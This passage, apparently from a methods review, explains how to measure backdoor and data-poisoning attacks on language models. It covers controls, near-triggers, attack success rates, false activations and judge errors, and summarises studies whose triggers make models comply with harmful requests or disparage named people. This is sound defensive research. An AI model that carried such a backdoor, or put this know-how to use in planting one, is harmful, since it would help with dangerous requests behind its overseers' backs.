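For the negative attack, the choice of control makes almost no difference, so training on questions about Biden can't explain the result. For the positive attack, the effect is 10.5 points with one control and 15 with the other. In the Python column, the poisoned model appears to be 3 points better at programming than the original, but a model trained on the same Python tasks with ordinary answers gains 1.8 of those points. The original solved 16 of the 164 problems, the model trained on ordinary answers 19, and the poisoned model 21, so chance could explain all of these differences. The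 comparison still illustrates how extra practice could be mistaken for a benefit of poisoning.

Filling the gap with harmless examples has a drawback too, because those examples also change the model. In another experiment, Yan and colleagues kept the poison at 0.5% of the data and added ordinary answers about Biden. As these rose from none to 1% of the data, the share of negative answers fell from 44.5% to 13.0%. Similarly, a control trained on correctly labeled reviews containing "isinglass" learns to ignore the word. It may then react to "isinglass" even less than a model never trained on the word, which would make the poison's effect look larger than it is.

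Leaving the poison out of the control dataset measures the effect of adding those examples, while keeping the prompts and replacing the bad answers measures the effect of the answers alone. Replacement has the practical advantage that every other example keeps its place in the training order. Even then, a small change in the data can change the result of training, and researchers can only tell how much of a difference is due to chance by repeating the runs.

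### How ToxScreen built its controls

*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) applies the matched-control approach on a large scale. It is a collection of about 800 backdoored models, built to test whether an auditor can find a trigger without being told what it is. Hughes and colleagues made them from six chat models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, and trained a clean control for every configuration. The backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, label harmful messages "safe", answer in a very negative tone, or disparage one particular person. The triggers include the word "pls", a statement of the year, a set of phrases for Joe Biden and a style of slang.

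The training data for a poisoned model has three parts. The planted examples pair instructions that contain the trigger with answers that show the target behaviour. A second set pairs the same instructions, without the trigger, with normal answers. The rest are everyday instructions that preserve the model's general abilities. For example, if the trigger is "pls" and the target behaviour is complying with harmful requests, a planted example pairs a harmful request containing "pls" with a compliant answer, and the second set pairs the same request without "pls" with a refusal. Because the two requests differ only in the trigger, only the trigger predicts which answer is right.

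The control trains on everything except the planted examples, with nothing added in their place, so it trains on less data than the poisoned model. If the two clean parts contain 1,000 examples, it takes about 111 poisoned examples to make up 10% of the total, as in most of the models. The poisoned model then trains on 11% more data than its control. At a poisoning rate of 1%, the difference is only 1%. If performance changed steadily as the poisoning rate rose, some of the change could be due to the amount of training.

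The control model trains on the same harmful requests, paired with refusals, so exposure to the subject is well controlled. But it never trains on the word "pls" in that position, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the compliant answers from any effect of exposure to the word. The statement of the year is better controlled, because the control model trains on nearly the whole phrase. The normal examples contain "the year is 2026" and the planted ones contain "the year is 2027".

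The omission matters most in the models that disparage Elon Musk. Removing Musk from a question about him changes the question, so the paired examples are about other subjects and give the control no training on questions about Musk. Any difference between the two models on this subject is most likely due to the negative answers, but fine-tuning on so many questions about one man could contribute. A further control could train on the same questions with neutral answers, as Yan and colleagues did for Biden. Judging by their results, exposure to the questions alone probably has little effect.

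In ToxScreen's main table of success rates, "Clean" means inputs without the trigger, not the control models. The table's 45% for a 12-billion-parameter model on harmful requests is therefore how often a poisoned model complied without the trigger.

### Removing the trigger or replacing it

The simplest control input is the same prompt without the trigger. But deleting the trigger also makes the prompt shorter and often less odd. A poisoned model might react to any out-of-place word, and comparing prompts with and without the trigger "isinglass" would not reveal this. The developer can test for this by replacing the trigger with a neutral string, such as another rare noun.

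While searching for triggers, Hughes and colleagues in effect ran this test on about 24,000 random tokens, inserting each one where the trigger would go in about 150 prompts. In Llama-3.1-8B poisoned to comply with harmful requests, the planted trigger succeeded 97% of the time, but the median random token succeeded 53% of the time, more than half the trigger's rate. In a 4-billion-parameter model poisoned to label harmful messages "safe", 97% of the random tokens changed the label, so the trigger's high success rate there is almost no evidence of an effect specific to the trigger.

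The experimenter still needs the unaltered prompts, since the model may comply with half of those too. The string that replaces the trigger should be neutral for the task and resemble the trigger in length, rarity and position. Adding it to a prompt should not change how the clean control model responds. In a film review, "rubbish" would be a poor substitute for "isinglass" because it expresses an opinion of the film.

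### Near-triggers

A near-trigger resembles the trigger more closely than a neutral string does, and it tests how precisely the model has learned the trigger. Souly and colleagues use a phrase that looks similar to theirs and report the near-trigger accuracy:

**Near-trigger accuracy = near-trigger inputs on which the model does not show the target behaviour ÷ all near-trigger inputs**

Suppose the developer of the review classifier adds "fibreglass" to 500 negative reviews and the poisoned model labels 65 of them positive. Its near-trigger accuracy is 435 ÷ 500, or 87%. At the 9% rate in the invented results above, the poisoned model would label 45 of these reviews positive even without the added word, so the word adds 20 errors. The clean control model would label 30 positive without the word and perhaps 35 with it, so the word adds 5 errors there. The backdoor reacting to the wrong word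 therefore accounts for only about 15 of the 65 errors, or 3% of the 500 reviews.

The calculation is simpler when the target behaviour never occurs without the trigger. Souly and colleagues' poisoned Llama model complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none of those without it. It complied with 7% of requests that contained a phrase similar to the trigger (a near-trigger accuracy of 93%).

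Tests on ordinary untriggered inputs can miss this kind of imprecision. Souly and colleagues also poisoned Pythia models to switch from English to German after a trigger. The poison had no effect on untriggered text, but near-trigger accuracy fell somewhat, then recovered to nearly 100% as the models continued training on clean data. A test at the end of training would have found a more precise trigger than an earlier test, so experimenters have to compare models at the same stage of training.

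Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs*, measured how the effect weakens when the input only partly matches the trigger. They poisoned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to mislabel texts containing "James Bond", and it did so 86.8% of the time. It mislabeled 42.7% of texts with "James" alone and 40.8% with "Bond" alone. It also mislabeled about 20% of texts with "Tom Jerry", a name in none of the planted examples, and they treat this as the model's ordinary error rate. After subtracting that rate, half of the name has about a third of the effect of the whole. A test with only "James Bond" and "Tom Jerry" would not have shown this partial effect.

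It also matters whether the model has trained on the near-triggers. Khilar's training data includes decoys, which share part of the trigger's wording but come with honest answers, so that a detector can't succeed merely by detecting that some opening phrase is special. Because the model was trained to behave normally on the decoys, its doing so is weak evidence about how it behaves on other similar phrases. Khilar thinks it plausible that near-variants of a trigger also work, and so calls what the method recovers a "trigger-equivalent token".

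### When the trigger is a concept

If the trigger is a subject, the near-triggers are related subjects. Yan and colleagues asked their Biden model 200 questions about each of nine other people. It was negative in 36.0% of its answers about Donald Trump, and clean Alpaca in 35.5%, a difference of one answer in 200. Without the clean model's rate, the 36.0% would look like a serious leak, because it is not far below the 44.5% for Biden. For Kamala Harris, whom their similarity measure placed closest to Biden, the rate rose from 0% to 1.5%. The attack on Python code was also fairly specific. The planted line appeared in 39.6% of answers to Python problems and 3.0% of answers to Java problems.

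Hughes and colleagues found that the trigger was much less precise in one of their models, Llama-3.1-8B. The planted examples contained phrases such as "President Biden" and "POTUS Joe", but not "Joe Biden", which the test used. "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also set off the target behaviour in this model, with success rates of up to 97%. They conclude that the model had generalised from Biden to prominent US politicians.

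Whether to call this a false activation or a broader trigger depends on whether "trigger" means the one the designer intended or the one the model learned. Measured against the designer's intention, "Barack Obama" is a near-trigger, and a 97% success rate means a near-trigger accuracy of 3%. But "broader trigger" seems to describe the model more accurately. "False activation" suggests an occasional mistake, like the 7% in the poisoned Llama model of Souly and colleagues, whereas 97% is as reliable as many planted triggers. The training data also did little to limit the trigger to Biden. The paired examples with normal answers left the Biden phrase out, so "mentions Biden" and "mentions a US president" predicted the planted answers equally well.

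It is unclear how broad the trigger is. All three names belong to US presidents, so the trigger could also be presidents, famous men or any full name. Some of the 97% may have nothing to do with politics, since random tokens had a median of 53% in the same base model with the same kind of target behaviour. Testing the names of a foreign leader, an actor and an unknown person on both the poisoned model and its control would narrow the possibilities.

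Planting several similar phrases may widen a trigger. When Sivapiromrat and colleagues poisoned a model with other names whose internal representations were close to that of "James Bond", the success rate for "James" alone rose from 42.7% to 70.9%. That could help explain why a trigger built from a set of Biden phrases spread to other presidents. It doesn't explain why Yan and colleagues' model, trained on hundreds of different questions about Biden, treated Trump almost exactly as before. They trained the model to adopt an attitude to Biden himself, which may transfer to someone else less easily than compliance with an unrelated request, but neither experiment tests this.

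How experimenters classify near-triggers affects the reported results. Prompts about Obama, for example, would add to the false activations if classified as untriggered inputs and to the successes if classified as triggered ones. It is better to choose the near-triggers before testing and publish a separate activation rate for each.

### The trigger on other tasks and in conversations

Another control uses the same trigger with a different task. If a backdoor is supposed to make a model comply with harmful requests, the experimenter can add the trigger to a harmless request, which the model should answer as usual.

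Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Plants the Trigger*, include this control in a test for conversations, where the trigger and the request can come in different turns. Their trigger is the word "dormant" in the model's own first reply, and the target behaviour is complying with a harmful request in the next turn. They use three sets of conversations, each with 200 turns:

| First turn | Second turn | Expected behaviour of the poisoned model |
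|---|---|---|
| Question that tends to elicit "dormant" | Harmful request | Complies if the word appeared |
| Question that tends to elicit "dormant" | Harmless request | Answers normally |
| Ordinary question | Harmful request | Refuses |

Zhang and colleagues poisoned four models at three poisoning rates. Once "dormant" had appeared, the models complied with 83.8% to 100% of harmful requests. With harmless requests, the lowest rate of normal answers was 97.0%, or one abnormal answer in 33. After an ordinary first turn, the models refused at least 96% of harmful requests. For the unpoisoned models, they report only a general chat benchmark, so these figures show what the trigger does within a poisoned model, but the clean models' half of the four-cell contrast is missing.

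Sometimes a model answered the first question without using "dormant". These conversations make a good near-trigger because they have the right subject but lack the word. After them, Google's Gemma-7B, poisoned at a rate of 5%, refused 82.7% of harmful requests, compared with 99% after an ordinary question. It complied with 13 of 75 requests in the first case and 1 of 100 in the second, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the trigger word is necessary, but in this model something else in those conversations, perhaps a synonym such as "inactive", seems to have had a weaker version of the same effect. In most of the other poisoned models, the gap was only a few points or absent.

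Replacing a single word avoids this ambiguity because the rest of the conversation stays the same. Zhang and colleagues built 100 pairs of conversations that ended in the same harmful request and differed only in whether the first reply contained "dormant" or "serene". In 95 of the pairs, an internal signal associated with refusing was weaker after "dormant" than after "serene". They measured the signal without having the model write any answers, so the experiment isolates the word's effect on the signal but doesn't measure how often the model complies after "serene".

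## Measuring whether the trigger worked

The experimenter has to decide which outputs count as successes. This is easy for the review classifier, because the output is either the target label or it isn't. But a chat model can recommend an attacker's product in many different wordings, or recommend it only weakly. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) notes that attackers define their own condition for success, so two studies can both report an ASR of 60% while using different definitions of success.

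Suppose someone has poisoned a chatbot to answer "You should buy a Norvik printer" when a trigger appears. A tester asks 100 triggered questions about which printer to buy and sorts the answers:

| Answer | Number |
|---|---|
| Exactly the attacker's sentence | 40 |
| Recommends Norvik in other words | 20 |
| Mentions Norvik but recommends another brand | 10 |
| Recommends another brand without mentioning Norvik | 10 |
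| Recommends nothing (a refusal, gibberish or another subject) | 20 |

Exact matching gives an ASR of 40%. Searching for "Norvik" gives 70%, although ten of those answers steer the user to another brand. A reader who judges the meaning gets 60%, or 75% after excluding the 20 answers that recommend nothing. A tester who chooses the rule after seeing the answers can largely determine the result, so it is better to choose the rule beforehand.

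### Which inputs count

The first choice is whether to include inputs that already belong to the target class. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) leaves them out by definition, which avoids the 50% "success" of a review classifier with no backdoor. Published tables don't always make the choice clear. Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *ELBA-Bench*, tested a text version of the BadNets attack on Llama-2-7B-Chat with four datasets:

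| Dataset | Categories | Reported ASR | Share of one category, if all are equally common |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 2 | 51.50% | 50% |
| SMS (text messages) | 2 | 54.00% | 50% |
| AG News (news topics) | 4 | 27.38% | 25% |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia entries) | 14 | 7.93% | 7.1% |

The attack probably failed on all four datasets. The reported ASR is about half on the film reviews and very low on the encyclopedia entries, but all four figures are close to what a model would score if it ignored the trigger and the test included the target class. If the target class makes up a share s of the inputs and the model labels all of those correctly, the ASR on the remaining inputs is (reported ASR − s) ÷ (1 − s), which gives about 3%, 8%, 3% and 1%. The model's ordinary error rates on these datasets are between 2% and 6%.

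When a trigger rewrites the input, as in the style attacks described earlier, the input may also need a new label. *A Unified Evaluation of Textual Backdoor Learning* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) scored how similar triggered film reviews were to the originals. Reviews with an inserted word scored 93 out of 100, and reviews rewritten in another style scored 59. Researchers can use such scores to find reviews that may need relabeling, but not to choose the new labels.

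### Which outputs count

Exact matching suits target behaviours that have only one form. *MirageBackdoor* (2026), for example, counts a success only if the model's answer equals the one the attacker specified. A fixed target may still need a looser match. In their study of poisoned agents, Hu and colleagues counted the attacker's command as a success with any combination of options, but did not count a mention of the web address alone. They then had a language model check a sample of the matches. For the file-path trigger, it judged that 98.5% of the sampled commands would download and run the script.

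For longer outputs, some experimenters measure similarity to the attacker's text and set a threshold for success. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, used BERTScore, which compares two texts through a language model's internal representations of their words, and counted scores above 85% as successes. A BadNets-style attack on Llama 2 had an ASR of only 1.00%, although its outputs averaged a score of 61.74%. On three other models the same attack averaged about 46% and almost never succeeded, so 46% is roughly the score of unrelated text. If every Llama output had been either a perfect copy or unrelated text, nearly 30% would have had to be copies to average 61.74%. Many outputs must therefore have partly matched the target, but the ASR counts these as failures.

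The trigger may not have caused that. The same model's untriggered answers also scored unusually high against their reference answers (79.81%, compared with 73.49% for a model trained without poison), so its general style may have changed. Comparing its untriggered answers with the attacker's text would help show whether the trigger was the cause.

When the target is an opinion or a kind of thing, the scoring rule needs a list of acceptable words. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) asks a model for its favourite of something, wording the question 50 ways, and reports two rates. For an attack promoting Catholicism, one rate counts only "Catholicism" and the other also counts related terms such as "Christianity". The paper also asks for the model's least favourite, to distinguish a model that prefers Catholicism from one that only mentions it more often.

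*Localize-and-Detect* (2026) takes its lists of words to match from the poisoned training answers before scoring any outputs. For a model poisoned to name a famous male pop singer, the list includes Justin Bieber and Bruno Mars. The unpoisoned base model produced a listed name in at most 3.3% of its answers, so accidental matches were rare. The choice of words still affected results near the paper's 60% ASR cut-off. Two models with ASRs of 60.0% and 61.1% fell below it when names that occurred in only one poisoned answer were removed from the lists.

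Experimenters can also measure a model's preference without having it generate text. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model assigns to two completions that are identical except that the names of two competing companies are swapped. The attack succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the completion that favours the attacker's company. This method detects shifts too small to appear in a few generated answers. But the attack would count as successful about half the time on a model with no consistent preference, and the measure doesn't show that the model would ever write either completion.

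A graded score avoids the need for a cut-off. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rate the negativity of answers from 0 to 10, then divided the ratings by 10. An average of 0.5 could mean that half the answers were as hostile as possible or that all were moderately critical, so the distribution matters too. The score also cannot fall below 0. The unpoisoned model scored 0.13, so an attack meant to make it more positive could lower the score by at most 0.13. The largest drop was 0.03, which is small but about a quarter of the maximum possible.

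### Refusal phrases, classifiers and language-model judges

Many backdoors aim to make a model comply with harmful requests. The easiest way to measure whether they worked is to search the model's answers for refusal phrases such as "I cannot assist" and count every answer without one as a success. Experiments also score answers with a classifier trained on human preferences, or with a language model, usually called a judge, that follows written scoring instructions.

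Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared the three methods. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to answer requests it would normally refuse, and they require no poisoning, but the scoring problem is the same. The study tried eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests:

| Scoring method | All eight attacks | Translation into less common languages | Fictional scenarios |
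|---|---|---|---|
| No refusal phrase | 68.3% | 96.0% | 66.0% |
| Trained classifier | 20.0% | 62.7% | 0.0% |
| Language-model judge | 26.8% | 2.7% | 37.3% |

Translation ranks best of the eight attacks when success is measured by refusal phrases and worst when it is measured by the judge. The reason is fairly clear for one model, Vicuna. In 31 of the 50 answers the researchers reviewed, it had translated the request back into English. Such an answer contains no refusal but doesn't help with the request.

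The classifier is stricter than the judge for fictional scenarios, so the judge is not always the stricter of the two. People would have to label the individual answers to determine which is right, and Nguyen and colleagues did this only informally. In another experiment, they estimated a success rate of about 42%, compared with 50% from the judge and 100% from checking for refusal phrases. This favours the judge, but the evidence is weak because it rests on one person's impressions.

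Backdoor experiments must at least score a given behaviour the same way in every experimental condition. In ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues use a fixed method for each target behaviour, whether or not the trigger is present. They score compliance with harmful requests using a trained classifier and a check for refusal phrases, and they score the "safe" label using only a text match.

### Success among the relevant outputs

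Some target behaviours can only occur when an output addresses a particular subject. For the models that disparage Elon Musk, Hughes and colleagues have a judge label each answer's attitude to him as negative, neutral or positive, or mark it "not applicable" if he doesn't come up. They then compute a conditional ASR:

**Conditional ASR = outputs that are negative about the subject ÷ outputs that discuss the subject**

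Conditional ASR is calculated only over answers that discuss Musk, so hostility towards someone else doesn't count. It measures the model's attitude when it discusses him, but not how often it does so. If a model discusses him in 10 of 100 answers and disparages him in 9, its conditional ASR is 90%, but a user would see the target behaviour in only 9% of answers. An attack that made a model incoherent most of the time could still score highly.

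Comparisons between models are harder to interpret, because poisoning can change which outputs are counted. Suppose a clean control model discusses Musk in 90 of 100 answers and is negative in 9, while the poisoned model discusses him in 30 and is negative in 27. Among answers that discuss him, the negative share rises from 10% to 90%, or 80 points, but among all answers it rises from 9% to 27%, or 18 points. The poisoned model may be avoiding him on questions where it would have been neutral. Reporting both rates, along with the share of outputs that discuss the subject, lets readers see this.

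The overall attack success rate can also mislead. *Distributed Denial of Science* (2026) tested AI research assistants that might find a falsified dataset online and use it in an analysis, with no poisoning of their training. Some task wordings seemed to make the assistants more resistant, but much of that resistance came from never retrieving the false data. The overall rate measures how often the attack succeeds in the conditions tested. Measuring how well the assistants resist the false data once they have it requires the success rate among only the runs that retrieved it.

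### One attempt or many

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce the target behaviour on one attempt and not on the next. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then

**Chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k**

If an attack has a 1% chance of working on each attempt, its chance of working at least once is about 28% over 32 attempts and 98% over 400. With a 5% chance per attempt, it is about 81% over 32 attempts. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) criticises studies that compare one attack's best result in 392 tries with another's single try, likening this to comparing two-year survival under a treatment with three-year survival without it.

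Real attempts at the same prompt don't follow the formula, because some prompts work much better than others. Hu and colleagues' results show this, with the per-attempt figures in Appendix B of their paper. For the fully trained 4B agents, the two rates compare as follows:

| Trigger | Per attempt | At least once in 32 attempts | Expected if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path, average of three models | 50.9% | 92.7% | almost 100% |
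| Rare string, average of three models | 1.8% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Rare string, one model | 4.0% | 20.0% | 73% |

The last row shows that averaging over several models doesn't explain the gap. Suppose instead that the trigger has an 18% chance of working on one prompt in ten and never works on the rest. The average per attempt is then 1.8%, but the 32-attempt rate can't exceed 10%. These rates are close to the second row, though other mixtures of prompts would fit as well.

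The relevant figure depends on how people will use the model. The per-attempt rate gives the expected number of incidents, so a rate of 1.8% means about 18 incidents in every 1,000 triggered requests like those tested. The 32-attempt rate applies to someone who can keep resending the same request and needs only one success.

Hu and colleagues justify the 32-attempt rate differently, pointing out that a deployed agent will encounter the trigger over many turns and users. But 32 users would send different prompts. If each prompt is a random draw from the test set, the formula does apply, and the chance that at least one user gets the attacker's command from the single model is 73%. Their headline figure of 20.0% for that model therefore understates the danger in the situation they describe.

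Even this calculation is idealised, because requests from one company or one conversation resemble each other, and an attacker who rewords a failed request may do better than one who repeats it. The result also depends on how random the model's outputs are, which developers control through a setting called temperature. With no randomness, all 32 attempts at a prompt give the same result. *Comparison requires valid measurement* found that the average success rate per attempt hardly changed over most of the temperature range, but the spread of success rates across prompts changed greatly. Two models with the same per-attempt rate can therefore have quite different success rates over 32 attempts.

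Untriggered inputs need the same number of attempts as triggered ones. When Nguyen and colleagues sent Llama 2 their 50 harmful requests unaltered, the judge counted no successes with one answer per request, but at least one success for half of the requests with 100 answers each. Anyone who compared 100 triggered attempts with a single untriggered one could mistake the effect of repetition for the effect of the trigger.

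### False activation and what "0%" means

In one *ELBA-Bench* experiment, a poisoned Llama-2-13B had an ASR of 100% on text messages but a clean accuracy of only 50%. With two equally common categories, a model that gave every message the attacker's label would score exactly that. The false activation rate exposes such cases:

**False activation rate = untriggered inputs on which the model shows the target behaviour ÷ all untriggered inputs**

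A model with good clean accuracy can still have some kinds of false activation. Another poisoned model in *ELBA-Bench* classified tweets, and its trigger was supposed to require several words together. It had an ASR of 100% and a clean accuracy of 92.5%, but it also gave the target label to 99% of inputs containing a false trigger.

Papers often report false activation as "0%", which means little without the sample size. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false activations in n independent trials is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit on p at 95% confidence, which is close to 3 ÷ n for small rates. A model with no false activations in 1,000 trials could still have a rate of about 0.3%. At that rate, a service that handles a million requests a day could have 3,000 false activations in that time. To lower the limit to one in 100,000, a tester would need about 300,000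 trials without a false activation.

The trials also have to be independent. Hu and colleagues' agents never wrote the attacker's command in 32 attempts at each of 300 ordinary requests. Treating these as 9,600 separate trials gives an upper limit of 0.03% per attempt. But attempts at the same request tend to succeed or fail together. Counting each request as one trial gives an upper limit of 1% on the share of such requests that would set off the command at least once in 32 attempts.

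### Sampling error and paired prompts

Rates above zero need a margin of error too. If a model shows the target behaviour on 48 of 50 triggered inputs, its ASR is 96%, but the 95% interval runs from about 87% to 99%. With 960 of 1,000 the interval narrows to between 95% and 97%. These are Wilson intervals, which for an observed rate r in n trials, with z = 1.96, have the limits

**[r + z²/2n ± z√(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)**

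The more familiar confidence interval for a success rate r over n trials, r ± z√(r(1 − r)/n), is unreliable when r is near 0 or 100%, as it is in many backdoor results. For 50 successes in 50 trials, it has zero width, while the 95% Wilson interval (z = 1.96) runs from about 93% to 100%.

*Distributed Denial of Science* reports that its attack succeeded at least partly in 59.33% of 450 runs, with a confidence interval from 54.73% to 63.77%. Leaving out partial successes would lower the rate by 9.78 percentage points, about twice the margin of error, so the definition of success can affect the result more than sampling error does.

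The best way to compare triggered and untriggered inputs is to use the same prompts for both. Liu and colleagues, whose trigger is an emotional style of writing, rewrote 200 prompts in each of four emotional styles, then rewrote them again to remove the emotion. The attack success rate was 93% to 99% for the emotional versions and 0% for the versions without emotion. Both versions asked for the same thing and had been through a rewriting program, so neither the subject nor the rewriting can explain the gap.

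Pairing also reduces sampling error if the analysis uses the pairs. For each prompt, the tester records whether the target behaviour appeared only with the trigger, only without it, in both conditions or in neither. If the behaviour appeared only with the trigger for b prompts and only without it for c prompts, the trigger's effect is (b − c) ÷ n, where n is the total number of prompts. Prompts with the same result in both conditions do not affect b − c.

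In the invented results for the review classifier, "isinglass" raised the clean control model's rate of wrong "positive" labels from 6% to 14% on 1,000 negative reviews. If the two rates are treated as separate samples, the effect is 8 points, plus or minus 2.6. If all 60 reviews the model got wrong without the word were also among the 140 it got wrong with it, then 80 reviews were wrong only with the word (b) and none were wrong only without it (c), and the margin shrinks to 1.7 points. This gain in precision disappears if the model gets mostly different reviews wrong with the word than without it.

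The same idea applies to all four cells. The tester computes the difference-in-differences for each prompt, averages the results, and divides their standard deviation by √n to get the standard error. If each prompt has several attempts, the tester averages those first, so that 32 attempts at 1,000 prompts aren't counted as 32,000 independent results. None of these intervals covers the differences between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

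### When the judge is wrong

So far the calculations have assumed that the scoring is correct. Suppose a judge recognises a share q₁ of real successes (its sensitivity) and correctly rejects a share q₀ of failures (its specificity). As *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains, the raw rate it reports is then generally biased. If the true rate is t,

**Reported rate = q₁t + (1 − q₀)(1 − t)**

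When the judge makes errors at the same rates in two cells, the reported difference between them is the true difference multiplied by q₁ + q₀ − 1. A judge with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 98% would shrink a 20-point effect to 18.6 points but couldn't create one from nothing. Errors at different rates are much worse, as these invented figures show:

| Outputs | True rate | Sensitivity | False alarms (1 − q₀) | Reported rate |
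|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untriggered | 10% | 95% | 2% | 11.3% |
| Triggered, trigger has no effect | 10% | 95% | 12% | 20.3% |
| Triggered, trigger has a large effect | 30% | 40% | 2% | 13.4% |

In the second row, extra false alarms create a 9-point effect. In the third, the judge misses so many real successes that a 20-point effect shrinks to about 2 points.

A judge's error rate may differ between triggered and untriggered outputs, because a trigger can change the style of an output as well as its content. Nguyen and colleagues had three language models rate answers before and after they were rewritten in a fearful tone, with the information meant to stay the same. The ratings fell by 0.44, 0.86 and 1.95 points out of 10. A judge that reacts to tone could therefore score triggered and untriggered outputs differently even when they are equally helpful or harmful. Using the same judge for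 every experimental condition, as Hughes and colleagues do, is necessary but doesn't guarantee equal error rates.

Repeated attempts make false alarms more serious. In Nguyen and colleagues' example, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of failures as successes would record a success for about 39.5% of prompts after 50 attempts each, even if every attempt failed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) shows this effect in a jailbreak called BoN, which had the highest attack success rate (ASR) in one comparison but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's ASR by the share of its flagged outputs that were really harmful.

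If people label a sample of the outputs, an experimenter can estimate the judge's error rates and solve the equation for t:

**Corrected rate = (reported rate + q₀ − 1) ÷ (q₁ + q₀ − 1)**

A judge's error rates can differ between the models it grades, so they should not be estimated once and used everywhere. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two language models on exam questions. In biology, q₁ + q₀ − 1 was about 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, with the same judge. Sharing one set of error rates between models could make the more accurate one look clearly worse. A backdoor experiment should therefore have people label outputs from all four cells.

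Existing audits often fall short of that. Xia and colleagues had people check 600 of their judge's decisions about a poisoned counselling chatbot, and the people agreed with 577 (96.2%). The judge missed 20 successful attacks and wrongly counted 3 failed ones as successes, so it made the attack look slightly weaker than it was. The check did not include the clean model's responses. If the judge made different errors on those, the comparison between the models could be off by more than the agreement rate suggests.

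Blinding can prevent some of these errors. The experimenter mixes the outputs from all four cells, removes the trigger from any prompt the judge sees, and conceals which model wrote each output. The judge in *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* reads the user's question along with the answer, which helps it recognise an ordinary reply but would reveal the condition if the trigger were still there. Human reviewers should be blinded too, and Nguyen and colleagues recommend recording whether reviewers knew which attack or model they were assessing. Full blinding is impossible when the trigger is a subject, such as Elon Musk, or when the output repeats the trigger. Choosing a judge unrelated to the poison also helps. Das and colleagues avoided GPT-4 because it had written some of their poisoned answers.

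In *Defense-as-Skill* (2026), a study of attacks on AI agents, the judge's errors were the opposite of those that Xia and colleagues found. Human reviewers checked equal numbers of judged successes and judged failures from the final results and agreed with 98% of the labels. Every disagreement was a false success, so about 4% of the judged successes were wrong. The reviewers overturned none of the judged failures, but the paper warns that the judge may still miss some successes. By the 3 ÷ n rule, if reviewers confirm 50 out of 50 judged failures, up to 6% of all judged failures could still be successes. For an attack with a reported ASR of 10%, the true rate could then be as high as about 15%.

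## Measuring loss of performance

An attack success rate measures only how often the model does what the attacker wanted. The planted examples, the trigger, or an attempt to remove the backdoor can also make the model worse at its ordinary work. Comparing different cells shows which of these caused a loss. The figures below come from the invented results for the review classifier.

| Loss | Comparison | Isinglass example |
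|---|---|---|
| On untriggered inputs, because of the poison | Clean control untriggered − poisoned untriggered | 94 − 92 = 2 points |
| Harm that the trigger does to any model | Clean control untriggered − clean control triggered | 94 − 91 = 3 points |
| Further loss when a poisoned model meets the trigger | Accuracy contrast with its sign reversed | (92 − 52) − (94 − 91) = 37 points |
| Damage from trying to remove the backdoor | Same model on the same inputs, before − after | Needs new tests |

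The losses of 2, 3 and 37 points add up to 42, the difference between the clean control model's score on ordinary reviews (94%) and the poisoned model's score on triggered ones (52%). An experimenter who tested only those two combinations could measure the total loss but couldn't tell how much each cause contributed.

In this example, the 37 points mostly measure the attack's success again, because every negative review that the trigger turns "positive" is also a wrong answer. In a model that writes text, the trigger can cause damage the attacker didn't intend, such as nonsense where the attacker wanted a fluent answer. Experimenters therefore need to measure the quality of triggered outputs separately from the ASR.

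### Perplexity

Accuracy requires questions with right answers. For free text, researchers often use perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to a language model. The model reads the text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each token given the ones before it. If the N tokens of the text have probabilities p₁ to p_N, then

**Perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)**

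Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001 and the fourth root of the product is 0.1, so the perplexity is 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10. On average, the model's uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among ten equally likely tokens. In a text this short, a single surprising token can change the perplexity a lot. If the last probability were 0.1 instead of 0.01, the perplexity would be 5.6.

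Researchers use perplexity in two ways that are easy to confuse. They compute the perplexity of a model's output with a different model to check whether the output makes sense. They compute the model's own perplexity on ordinary text from outside its training data to measure how well it has learned language.

### The gibberish experiment

The pre-training study by Zhang and colleagues used perplexity to judge what poisoned models wrote. It was the first to test whether poison in a language model's pre-training data, the large body of general text it first learns from, still affects the model after further training turns it into a chatbot. The researchers trained models of five sizes, from about 600 million to 7 billion parameters, on 100 billion tokens each. Poison made up 0.1% of the data in the main experiments. The attack most relevant here aimed to make the models produce gibberish.

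Zhang and colleagues gave the finished chatbots instructions from a public collection, with and without the trigger at the end. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity under Llama-3-8B-Instruct was above 100, which means that the geometric mean of the probabilities this model gave the tokens was below 1%. With the trigger, the poisoned models produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. Without it, their responses were indistinguishable from those of the clean models. The researchers also gave the triggered prompts to the clean models, to check how much the trigger degrades responses without poisoning.

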